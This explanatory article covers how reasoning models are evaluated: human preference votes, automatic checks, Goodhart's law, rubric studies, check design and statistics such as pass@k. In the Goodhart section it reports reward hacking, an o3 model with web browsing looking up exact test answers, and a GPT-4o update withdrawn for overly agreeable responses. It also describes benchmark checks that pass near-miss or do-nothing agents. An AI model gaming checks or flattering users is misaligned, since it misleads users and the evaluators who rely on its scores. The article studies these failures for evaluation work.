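# Human preference and automatic checking in the evaluation of reasoning models

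## Reasoning models and the two ways of scoring them

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. There are two main ways to judge which of two such models is better. People can read two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Each choice is a pairwise preference, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters choose its answer. A program can also score each answer by a fixed rule, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running it against tests. That score is a verifiable reward, and the program is an automatic check, or check.

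The two methods can give different pictures of the same model. An early case is OpenAI's own test of its first reasoning model.

### o1-preview against GPT-4o, September 2024

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time, which did not work through a long chain of steps before answering.

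On tasks that can be checked automatically, o1-preview scored far higher than GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad whose whole-number answers a program can mark, o1-preview scored 44.6% at pass@1 (one attempt per problem) and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. OpenAI also simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site where tests decide whether a submission is right, and allowed ten submissions per problem. In these contests, o1-preview reached an Elo rating of 1,258 (62nd percentile among human competitors) and GPT-4o reached 808 (11th percentile). OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% in the body and 9.3% in the appendix, but the gap between the models is so wide that the discrepancy hardly matters.

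OpenAI then showed human trainers one anonymised response from each model to challenging, open-ended prompts from a broad range of domains. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics. They did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model did not suit every use. *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, a website that collects evidence on o1, identifies these tasks as personal writing and text editing.

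OpenAI showed the win rates behind the "large margin" only in a chart and did not state them in the text. The chart's description on the Indonesian version of OpenAI's page mentions five horizontal bars with confidence intervals, a scale from 0 to 100 and a dashed reference line, but no values. Without them, "not preferred" could mean either a clear defeat or a near tie. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adopts the stronger reading that evaluators preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. *Reasoning Model Evaluations* makes the weaker claim, listing the same result under "No Improvement".

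Other results from the same months do not fit the pattern that reasoning training helps wherever a check exists and does little elsewhere. On GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions for AI assistants, *Reasoning Model Evaluations* lists 37% for o1-mini, the smaller counterpart of o1-preview, and 35% for GPT-4o. The site also warns that researchers tend to test reasoning models where they expect gains and may be less likely to report failures, so the published results probably make these models look better than they are.

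Votes also looked different on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. According to The Decoder's *Chatbot Arena OpenAI o1-preview and o1-mini beat the competition*, o1-preview and o1-mini did especially well there in mathematics, complex prompts and programming. The Decoder cautioned that the small sample could distort the ranking, since each model had just under 3,000 votes, far fewer than the established models. Visitors bring their own prompts and vote for their own reasons, so they could disagree with OpenAI's trainers about writing without either group being mistaken.

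### o3-pro against o3, June 2025

Nine months later OpenAI published another preference test, and this time writing ranked first. On 10 June 2025 it released o3-pro, a version of its reasoning model o3. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3 and is designed to think longer. How it does so is not public, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3-pro may be too smart for small talk* reports that some observers guess it runs several passes on each prompt and looks for a consensus.

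Expert reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3 in every category that OpenAI tested. The release notes again give the numbers only in a chart, but Johnivan (2025), in *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its ‘Most Intelligent Model’*, lists them as 64% over all queries and 64.9% for scientific analysis. The table below shows the categories closest to the 2024 test.

| | o1-preview against GPT-4o | o3-pro against o3 |
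|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2024 | June 2025 |
| Difference between the models | Reasoning model against a model without long reasoning | Same underlying model, longer thinking |
| Raters | "Human trainers" | Reviewers in "expert evaluations" |
| Data analysis | o1-preview preferred by a large margin | o3-pro preferred, 64.3% |
| Programming | o1-preview preferred by a large margin | o3-pro preferred, 62.7% |
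| Personal writing | o1-preview not preferred | o3-pro preferred, 66.7% |
| Number of votes | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Instructions to raters | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Treatment of ties | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The two tests in the writing row cannot show that reasoning models got better at writing between 2024 and 2025, mainly because the opponent changed. The 2024 opponent, GPT-4o, was a general-purpose model without long reasoning, whereas the 2025 opponent, o3, was itself a reasoning model. A win for o3-pro over o3 means that reviewers liked what the extra thinking added to a model that already reasoned. Even so, o3-pro could still lose to GPT-4o on the same writing prompts, a comparison that neither test included.

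The models had also changed in ways unrelated to thinking time. When OpenAI (2025) introduced o3, it described using roughly ten times as much computing power for both reinforcement learning and reasoning at answer time. It had trained the model to use tools such as web search, and it expected users to find the conversation more natural. Any of these changes could have affected a vote on a piece of personal writing. *More Reasoning for Harder Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that OpenAI set o3, the baseline, to medium effort in its tests. A higher setting might have made o3 harder to beat.

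The unpublished details limit what a reader can conclude from either test alone. A win rate of 66.7% could come from three votes or 3,000. The treatment of ties can change the figure by more than the gap between any two of the o3-pro categories. Suppose a model wins 50 comparisons, loses 25 and ties 25. Its win rate is 66.7% if the evaluator drops the ties, 62.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 50% if only outright wins count. Instructions also matter, because a reviewer told to look for errors may choose a different answer from a reviewer asked which one they would rather receive. OpenAI also did not say whether reviewers knew how long each answer had taken. This omission matters for o3-pro because the model can be slow. The Decoder describes a user who sent it a one-line greeting and waited at least four minutes for a one-line reply.

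Publishing such details takes only a paragraph. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper about training on preferences, reports them for a small human study of summaries. For one pair of models, the researchers drew 150 random comparisons, assigned two people to each and obtained 275 judgments. For another pair, they drew 100 comparisons and obtained 200 judgments. They ignored ties, which were about 1% of judgments. From these numbers, a reader can estimate how much of a difference could be due to chance.

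### Training on preferences and on verifiable rewards

Developers use votes and checks both to rank finished models and to train models through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Training with votes and training with checks differ in where the reward comes from.

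In the usual form of training on human preference, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much a rater would like an answer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, because training generates more answers than people could read. Direct preference optimization, the method named in the 2023 paper's title, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the recorded choices. Both methods train the language model on what certain people liked on certain prompts, and the model then applies what it learned to prompts that nobody rated.

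Training on verifiable rewards replaces the human rater with an automatic check. The model tries a mathematics problem many times, and a program gives 1 to attempts that end in the right number and 0 to the rest. For code, the program runs tests. Nobody has to read the attempts, so the developer can repeat this as often as its computing budget allows. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so the model can use any method to reach it, and long chains of reasoning are one of the things that help. However, the training needs a rule for deciding whether an answer is good, which is easy to write for an exam with numerical answers but hard to write for a letter of condolence.

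A developer can train a model with both human preference and automatic checking, one after the other or mixed. One plausible explanation for the 2024 result is that o1-preview practised on problems with checks, so it improved on those but did not improve in writing. OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this. Its announcement attributes the gains to large-scale reinforcement learning without specifying what earned a reward, and *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* lists the training among the undisclosed details.

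The same signals can also help choose an answer after training. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI had a further-trained version of o1 write many candidate programs for each problem and submit 50 of them, selected using the contest's public test cases, test cases the model had written, and a learned scoring function. The system scored 213 points, while random selection from the same candidates would have scored 156 on average. An evaluator who runs the model without this selection procedure should therefore expect a lower score.

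### Goodhart's law

Using one signal for both training and evaluation has a cost. Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people steer by it. The mechanism is simple enough to write down. Let S be the score, Q the quality that the evaluator cares about, and E everything else that raises or lowers the score:

S = Q + E

If a model has never trained on S, there is no particular reason for E to be large, so a higher score is decent evidence of higher quality. Training on S rewards any increase in S, whether it comes from Q or E. If E is easier to raise than Q, training will raise E. A later ten-point gain in S may be ten points of Q, or two of Q and eight of E, and it is impossible to know which from the score alone.

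What E contains depends on the signal. With a check, E includes every way to pass without doing the intended task, and passing in such a way is reward hacking. OpenAI reported instances of it in its safety tests of the o1 models. The launch of o3 provided a plainer example of how a score can fail to reflect ability. OpenAI found that a model with web browsing can sometimes look up the exact answer to a test question, and a check that only compares answers would pass it. OpenAI blocked websites where it had seen this happen, had a second model read every attempt for signs of it, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong.

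With votes, E includes whatever pleases a rater without making the answer better, such as agreement with the rater's opinions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because its responses were overly agreeable, according to the *Model Release Notes*. The entry does not include a cause for the flattery, so it does not prove that training on votes produced it. It shows that a developer can release a model with this fault and discover it only afterwards.

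A score can still be informative after a model has trained on the signal behind it. A model that practised on thousands of old mathematics problems and then solves new ones has learned some mathematics. New problems rule out memorised answers, but not skills that work only in the format of the exam. An evaluator should therefore find out which signals a developer trained on, and give more weight to evidence from signals the developer did not use. Even for a blind vote, it can be hard to establish whether the developer trained on the same signal. OpenAI called its 2024 raters "human trainers", which suggests that they also produced training data. If they did, both models may already have been trained to please people like them.

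### Construct validity

Goodhart's law describes how a good measure becomes a bad one. Other measures were never suited to the claim they are used to support. Psychologists and test designers describe this problem in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure.

Most countries require learner drivers to pass a written test on the rules of the road. The test is a good measure of whether someone knows the rules but a poor measure of whether they can drive, because a person who has never driven can get full marks. The marking is equally accurate in both cases, so construct validity depends on both the score and what it is claimed to measure.

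An Elo rating of 1,258 on simulated Codeforces contests is good evidence that o1-preview could solve short, well-specified programming puzzles. Claiming that it was also useful for work on a large body of existing code would require a further argument, since the contests contain no such work. Win rates also support only limited conclusions. In August 2024 OpenAI updated GPT-4o after finding that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version. The company wrote in its release notes that it would have liked to tell users exactly how the responses differed, but was still researching how to measure and communicate such changes. The users' preferences were sound evidence that people liked the update, but OpenAI could not determine from them which quality people were responding to, or whether a user with a deadline would have wanted it.

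## Deciding which parts of a task can be checked automatically

Before choosing between votes and checks, an evaluator should write down in one sentence the claim that the result is meant to support. "Model A writes better code than model B" is too vague to test. An automatic check can settle whether model A's code gives the right output more often than model B's on small changes to a company's booking system, but only the company's developers can say whether they would rather maintain model A's code.

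The next step is to list what a typical request asks for and sort each requirement into one of three groups:

- A program can check it. The rule gives the same verdict every time, and a competent person would agree with the verdict.
- People can write it down as a criterion, but someone has to read the answer to apply it. "A reader who knows no statistics can follow the explanation" is of this kind.
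- People recognise it but cannot fully state it. Readers may largely agree on which of two stories is better, while no list of criteria they write picks out the same story.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to designing benchmark tasks, offers a rough test for which parts of a task can be checked automatically. Two experts read the request and each write a check for it. If the request is well specified, any answer that passes one check also passes the other. If an answer passes only one, the request leaves something open, and the evaluator has to clarify the wording or treat the open point as a matter of judgment. The guide rejects all tasks with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun".

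*Cowork-Gym* (2026), which describes a system for generating office tasks for AI agents, has a useful format for the list. Each requirement gets an expected outcome, the evidence that would show it, a check or rubric item that examines the evidence, and a weight. In that system, a language model fills in the entries and is instructed to reproduce the key results from the input files before trusting a reference answer, which is good advice for a person too.

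### Three small requests

Suppose a user asks a model to "write a function that merges overlapping bookings, each with a first and a last day." A program can run the function on bookings for 1–4 March and 3–6 March and check that it returns 1–6 March. Two experts would agree on that result, but they might disagree about whether to merge 1–4 March with 5–8 March, which share no day and have no gap between them. Adding "merge bookings only if they share a day" to the request removes the disagreement. A rubric can cover whether the variable names are informative and whether a comment explains the rule for neighbouring days. The remaining question is whether the code fits in with the rest of the system, which an experienced developer may see at once but struggle to explain.

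For data analysis, suppose a manager asks, "Which of our three shops lost the most revenue last year, and why?" A program can recompute each shop's revenue and check the shop and amount given in the answer. It can also check part of the "why". If the North shop went from 20,500 sales averaging £20 to 18,100 sales averaging £20, the drop in sales explains the whole loss of £48,000. But if the answer blames a new competitor, the program cannot confirm that from the sales data. *DataPraxis* (2026), a paper on generating data-analysis tasks, sorts criteria into verified, unverifiable, over-specified and refuted. It reserves "unverifiable" for claims that the data cannot settle, not claims that simply haven't been checked. The claim about the competitor is unverifiable in this sense, although a rubric can still be used to check whether the answer presents it as a guess. It is harder to write a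 rubric for whether the analyst picked out what the manager most needed to know.

The writing request is "In at most 120 words, tell Mrs Okafor that her piano will be ready on 23 May instead of 2 May." A program can count the words and look for the name and the new date. A rubric can cover whether the letter gives a reason, apologises and tells her whom to call. Two readers may also agree that one letter sounds sincere and another does not, even if they can't point to the sentence that makes the difference.

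The weights given to different criteria need care, because a letter with the wrong date has failed even if its tone is warm. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) recommends scoring validity, task completion and presentation separately for open-ended answers. With a single average, a high score for tone could offset the wrong date.

The number of requirements in the first group depends on the kind of task. *Interlock* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out long tasks, sorts 99,219 criteria by how an evaluator would verify them. The evaluator would inspect the delivered content for 44% of the criteria, recompute a result for 41%, compare files from before and after the task for 11%, and match text for 4%. Recomputation accounts for 58% of criteria in tasks that transform or migrate data, and inspection accounts for 54% in tasks that design or construct something. These figures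 are based on the declared methods, so they do not measure how often the checks are right.

### The CreativePreferences study

The third group's size is the hardest to estimate because people cannot say what belongs in it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it indirectly, by measuring how well programs and written criteria predict people's choices and how much better a model predicts them when it learns directly from those choices.

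Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million preference judgments, divided into 42 prediction tasks across seven domains: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. The researchers collected decisions that people had already made rather than asking anyone to rate texts. These decisions include a conference accepting a paper, an editor choosing a story for a prize, and readers upvoting a joke. Only about 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest are totals, including 219 million from engagement with news outlets' tweets. The main results on gaps come from 28 tasks.

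For each task, the researchers built three predictors:

- The first uses only programs that compute something from the text.
- The second adds rubrics. An AI judge scores each text on one written criterion at a time, for example whether a story reads aloud without stumbles.
- The third, the full model, is a language model trained on the texts and their outcomes. The researchers trained it with and without the criterion scores and used the better result.

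The predictors are nested in principle, because a program is a special case of a description in words, and a description cannot contain more information about the outcomes than the data it is based on. Any advantage of the second predictor over the first should therefore come from criteria that people can state but a program cannot check, and any advantage of the third over the second should come from what the criteria leave out.

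Spangher and colleagues measure each predictor by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly drawn preferred text a higher score than a randomly drawn non-preferred one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

Since 0.5 is worth nothing, they count only the part above it:

Articulated share = (AUC of programs and rubrics − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

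On WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for short fiction, the AUC for predicting upvotes was 0.609 with programs, 0.665 with programs and rubrics, and 0.792 with the full model. Since chance is 0.5, programs and rubrics together account for 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%, of the full model's improvement over chance. This is the articulated share of predictable preference, and the remaining 43% is the paper's "articulability gap". Programs alone account for 37%.

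### Controls for shortcuts and missing criteria

A gap of this kind could be an artefact if the full model uses shortcuts unrelated to quality, or if the researchers missed some criteria.

Spangher and colleagues looked for shortcuts by scoring texts with the words scrambled. If a criterion meant to measure pacing still predicts votes on scrambled text, it is measuring vocabulary or length. They also compared texts within groups, such as stories of similar length, and had a language model decide whether each remaining feature concerned the quality of the work or the circumstances of its publication. They then corrected for shortcuts by comparing only texts with the same level of the feature, deleting it from the text, or subtracting its effect statistically. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the others. The procedure identified the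 mark as a shortcut, even when a criterion described it as a matter of craft.

Correcting for 70 such features in the story task lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 to about 0.74, still well above the rubrics. However, the full model stayed ahead of the rubrics in only three of the 13 tasks with this correction. The correction also removes real quality that goes with a suspect feature; for example, a story can be better because it is longer. Spangher and colleagues therefore regard the other ten tasks as uninformative about the gap. That is reasonable, but the gap appears in far fewer tasks under the strictest control than in the headline results.

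For missing criteria, they borrowed capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not seen. If most of the criteria proposed in the last round of a search are already on the list, few are likely to remain. Let G be the AUC gained during the search and μ the share of last-round proposals that were new. The estimated limit on what further searching could add is:

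G × μ / (1 − μ)

For the stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, which gives 0.009. Adding this to the rubrics' AUC raises it to 0.674, well below 0.792.

The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. The researchers tested this by cutting searches short and comparing the limit with the gains from later rounds. The paper's main text reports that the limit held at all 30 cut-off points, but the results in its appendix show that it held at 18, with most failures early in a search.

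Another test added criteria found by other published methods. With these criteria and the allowance for undiscovered ones, the average unstated share over 13 tasks fell from 38% to 21%, so close to half of what first looked unstated may have been missing from the list.

### Results by domain

Across whole domains, programs and rubrics together accounted for at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they accounted for 61–85%. Programs alone accounted for 13–80%. The table gives one task per domain, with shares calculated from the AUCs that Spangher and colleagues report.

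| Domain | Outcome to predict | AUC, programs | AUC, programs and rubrics | AUC, full model | Share, programs | Share, programs and rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Votes on Stack Overflow answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 61% | 92% |
| Mathematics | Accepted answers on a question site | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 63% | 92% |
| Law and policy | Agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 64% | 88% |
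| Journalism | Placement on a homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 60% | 95% |
| Humour | Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 52% | 85% |
| Academia | Citations of a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 50% | 58% |
| Creative writing | Upvotes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 37% | 57% |

Single tasks can fall well below the figure for their domain, with the unstated share reaching 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. The percentages also cover only the preference that the full model could predict. For accepted mathematics answers, the 92% is a share of very little predictable preference, because the full model orders only 64 pairs in 100 correctly, compared with 50 expected by chance.

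In the median humour task, written criteria captured 85% of predictable preference, while programs captured 30%. The result for written criteria surprised the researchers, who had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to put into criteria. Rubrics may therefore be much more useful than automatic checks for evaluating jokes.

The gap also changes which answer an evaluator would pick. Spangher and colleagues compared the top choices of the full model and of the programs and rubrics in tasks where people chose among several texts. For stories, the full model was about six percentage points more likely to pick a text that people had preferred. In the citation task, when the two methods picked different papers, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the programs and rubrics.

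Programs meant to check mathematical correctness reached an AUC of at most 0.55 when predicting which answers were accepted, compared with 0.65–0.66 for the written criteria. If most answers to a question are correct, correctness cannot explain the choice between them, so this result does not show that people who ask mathematics questions don't care whether the answer is right. The programs were also weak. A language model wrote them to run on the text of the answer, and most had no answer key to compare it with. In another task, on competition problems, a key was available for 46% of the solutions. Whether a solution matched the key predicted its label with an AUC of 0.649, but added nothing to predictions from simpler features of the text.

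Few of the study's programs are checks in the sense used here. Of the 940 program features the researchers audited, only 17 tested whether something worked or was true, all of them for code changes. Another 918 were statistics about the text, such as its length or structure. The program for plot, for example, scores a story by its length, its number of paragraphs and how often words ending in "-ed" and "-ing" appear after the first third. Outside coding, the figure of 13–80% therefore measures how far superficial features of a text predict its reception, not how much of a task an evaluator could check.

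### What the labels measure

Upvotes, merges and prizes reflect many things besides quality. Readers can only upvote stories they have seen, and early votes can attract later ones. Spangher and colleagues cite experiments on cultural markets in which people judged the same works differently depending on what they knew of others' choices. In their own data, a story's posting time and order predicted its upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model that read the story. When they compared stories with similar positions in the posting order, the gap between the full model and the rubrics shrank by about 30%. For press releases, comparing only those from the same company reduced the gap from 0.107 to 0.065.

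Accepted mathematics answers and merged code changes are also imperfect labels. One person chooses which answer to accept, and may do so before better ones arrive. Maintainers decide whether to merge a code change based on their priorities as well as the code.

The gap tends to be larger when more people take part in the decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which members of a group share and absorb by taking part. Social influence could produce the same pattern, because popularity can build on itself more in a large crowd, and the correlation alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

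The researchers define the gap as what their full model learns from outcomes but their criteria miss. They rule out several other explanations for it, but they neither show nor claim to show that it is tacit knowledge. One of their experiments suggests that much of the gap can be put into words. They had a language model describe each story in about 60 words without seeing the votes or the criteria. A model trained on the descriptions alone kept 77% of the full model's advantage over the rubrics. A short description of a particular story can apparently convey things that a general list of criteria leaves out.

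The study may also overstate how much a rubric misses, because its rubrics were not the best that people could write. Language models proposed some of the criteria, others came from existing guidelines, and no domain expert wrote a rubric for the study. It could also understate how much a rubric misses, because the full model was still improving slowly with more data in the tasks where the researchers tested this. The study is good evidence that a rubric can miss things people respond to, and that it misses more in fiction than in answers to programming questions, but its percentages are too uncertain to use as weights in an evaluation.

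### Making more of a task checkable

Developers can move the boundary between the groups, and they have a strong reason to do so because training on verifiable rewards needs a score for every attempt. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey ways to get this score in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Where no exact check exists, developers use reward models, AI judges, agreement among a model's own answers, or the effects of an action in a simulated environment. Yang and colleagues warn that the scores of reward models and AI judges remain proxies, and that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

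The most modest approach is to divide the task. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes many important tasks as "only partially verifiable", because a prompt contains several requirements and an answer may meet only some of them. The method turns each prompt into a checklist, has a language model judge every item, and rewards the model being trained based on the results. Averaging many small judgments can reduce noise. It also gives credit to incomplete answers, as Dash and colleagues point out. A function that has clear names, a helpful comment, tidy formatting and the right input format but returns the wrong bookings would score 80% on a five-item checklist. The judgments are smaller, but a language model still makes them, so the items remain rubric items.

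*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) takes a bolder approach and turns open-ended training tasks into choices between answers, so a program can check exactly whether the model chose the right one. For a letter or a story, though, the answer key records an earlier judgment about quality. Choosing the better of two letters is also a different skill from writing one. Training on these choices may be a good way to improve a model's writing, but a high score on them would only be evidence that the model can recognise good letters.

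*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) avoids the need for an answer key by making writing or summarising part of a game. The game secretly makes one player the spy, the players produce their texts, and they vote on who the spy is. Because the spy's identity is on record, a program can score the guesses exactly, without a person or outside judge. Players also earn more for texts that attract fewer suspicious votes. The paper acknowledges that the real aim is a hidden quality that no check can measure. The program can establish who won, but not whether the winning texts are better written. That is a question of construct validity, and answering it would require comparing the winning texts with readers' blind choices.

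These methods give evaluators less reason to declare a whole task uncheckable. They do not help if the new check tests a different claim from the one the evaluator wrote down at the start. In that case, it can be better to have people judge the requirement, or to leave the task out and narrow the claim.

*OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks for AI agents, leaves out tasks that its programs cannot fully check. In a drawing program, for example, a check can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them as intended. The developers found 17 generated tasks with at least one requirement of this kind and excluded them from the benchmark and its reported results. They plan to release these tasks separately for work that combines checks with visual judgment. Because the paper gives the number and the reason, readers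 can see that the scores are weak evidence of how agents perform on work whose success depends on how it looks.

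## Building an automatic check and testing whether it is right

An automatic check has to find the answer in the model's response and then apply a rule to it, and either step can go wrong. A good check passes any solution that follows the instruction and fails any other, which is the standard Dan, Da and colleagues set for programming tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026).

### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is an exact match, which compares the answer with a stored one character by character. It works for the AIME, where answers are whole numbers. Elsewhere an answer can have several correct forms, such as 1/2, 0.5 and "one half". The evaluator then has to tell the model which form to use, or write a program that converts all the forms to a single one.

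Extracting an answer from a model's response can cause more trouble than comparing it with the correct answer. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, asked models to return code inside JSON, a data format that represents line breaks with special characters. Models sometimes encode the line breaks twice, and the pass rate falls almost to zero if the check does not undo the extra encoding. The researchers recorded how they extracted each answer so they could separate formatting failures from reasoning failures.

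For calculated numbers, the check needs a tolerance:

Difference from the reference ≤ the larger of A and R × reference

Here A is a fixed amount and R is a proportion. In the earlier example of the shop that lost £48,000 in revenue, setting R to 1% accepts anything from £47,520 to £48,480, so an analyst who forgot £300 of refunds would pass. The tolerance should cover the rounding differences between correct methods but exclude the most likely mistakes. If no tolerance does both, the evaluator can ask for an intermediate figure as well. The fixed amount matters when the reference is zero, because any proportion of zero is zero.

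The usual check for code is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the code on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Tests can show that code is wrong, but not that it is right on inputs they leave out. If every test of the booking function lists the bookings in date order, a function that fails on unsorted bookings will pass. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, has about 10 tests per problem, and its successor HumanEval+ has about 764. More tests make false accepts rarer, but passing them does not show that a project's maintainers would want the code.

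A proof checker, such as Lean, verifies that each step of a formally written proof follows from the rules of logic. It is very unlikely to pass a faulty proof of the statement in the file. Errors are more likely in the translation of the original problem into that statement. For example, subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0, and a translation that overlooks this can make a hard problem trivial. Someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language therefore has to read the statement, though not the proof.

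### Trying the check on known answers

Before scoring any model, the evaluator should run the check on a correct reference answer, an empty answer, correct answers that use other methods, and wrong answers that are nearly correct.

Testing a check on the reference answer and an empty answer takes little effort. Dan and colleagues did this for all 642 tasks in their benchmark and confirmed that the reference solution passes and an empty one fails. Testing a check on near misses reveals more. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating checks for agent tasks, tried deliberately inadequate results on the official checks of existing benchmarks. It found weak checks in 57 of the 146 tasks in τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer service. In 33 of these, the check passed a near miss, although it failed an agent that did nothing. In the other 24, an agent that did nothing satisfied the part of the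 check that compares databases. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the checks passed a corrupted output in only 6 of 66 tasks.

Correct answers that use other methods are harder to find, because the author of a check tends to imagine only one method. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer solve each task with a revised instruction, without seeing the original task or the reference solution. They kept the revision only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

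### Settings to fix and report

A reasoning model's score depends on how it was run. The setting most specific to these models is the thinking budget, which limits how much the model may write before it answers. Developers express it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or as an effort level such as "medium" or "high". If the budget runs out before the model answers, the check records a failure that may be unrelated to the problem's difficulty. The evaluator should count these cut-offs separately.

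Jadhav and colleagues had to use different settings for different models. They allowed ordinary models 512 tokens and the reasoning model o3-mini 4,096, because its hidden reasoning counts towards the limit. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for the ordinary models and 1 for o3-mini, which accepts no other value. They reported both differences, so readers can see that the settings changed along with the model.

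Time limits have a similar effect. Dan and colleagues gave each task 50 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, and 65 of those still passed with the code it had written by then. A shorter limit could have changed its place in the ranking. If resources allow, it is better to run each model at several thinking budgets and plot the score against cost. Otherwise, the evaluator should say whether the models had equal budgets or each had its best setting, because these are different comparisons.

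Evaluators also need to record which tools a model has, because a model that can run code or search the web may solve problems that it could not solve alone. The scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands, can also affect the score. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds each. GLM-5.3's score varied by only 0.9 percentage points, but Inkling's ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%.

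The remaining settings are the number of attempts per task and the rule for combining their results into a score. A sufficient note might read: "High effort, at most 32,000 tokens per attempt, code execution but no web access, ten attempts per task, score is the average share of attempts that pass."

### Single answers, pass@k and majority votes

A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual summary is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, the evaluator collects n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the number that pass, c.

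Imagine drawing k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, because they draw from the n − c attempts that failed. Every other draw contains at least one pass, so:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 3 of 10 attempts pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible draws contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

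Any five of the ten attempts are a fair trial of five attempts, so averaging over all such groups gives the right value in the long run. Treating 30% as the exact chance of success and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83.2%, but this method's estimates are too low on average. It raises the estimated failure rate to the fifth power, and an overestimate of that rate increases the fifth power more than an equal underestimate decreases it.

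Pass@k with a high k suits a user who can recognise a good attempt, such as a programmer with reliable tests. Pass@1 is the relevant score for a manager who receives five different revenue figures and cannot tell which is right.

Another option is a majority vote, in which the evaluator runs the model several times and scores only the most common final answer. Suppose the three correct attempts in the example all give 42. The vote is correct if the seven wrong attempts all give different numbers, but wrong if four of them agree on 36. The same ten attempts can score 30% at pass@1, 91.7% at pass@5, and either 100% or 0% by majority vote. Comparing one model's single answers with another's majority votes therefore mostly measures the scoring rule. Voting also requires a program to group equal answers, which is easy for numbers and hard for code.

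### Sampling error on 500 tasks

Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 tasks, or 60%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the model's rate on all tasks of the same kind, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022

A score of 60% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 55.7% to 64.3%. If another model attempted a separate set of 500 tasks, the two scores would have to differ by about 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

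It is more efficient to give both models the same tasks and look at where they differ. McNemar's test, which Jadhav and colleagues use, needs only the number of tasks that model A alone passes (b) and the number that model B alone passes (c):

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the models were equally good, a χ² value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. Suppose A passes 300 tasks and B passes 320. If A alone passes 20 tasks and B alone passes 40, χ² is 400/60, or 6.7, which is good evidence that B is better. If those counts are 80 and 100, χ² is only 400/180, or 2.2. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so an evaluator should publish the results for each task.

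Repeating each task reduces the standard error, but only up to a point. Suppose half of the variation in the 60% score comes from luck between attempts at the same task, and the rest from the choice of tasks. Four attempts per task would then lower the standard error from 2.2 to 1.7 points, but more attempts could never lower it below 1.5. The share due to luck can be large. In the scaffold experiment by Dan and colleagues, variation between runs of the same task accounted for 65% of the variation in results, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model.

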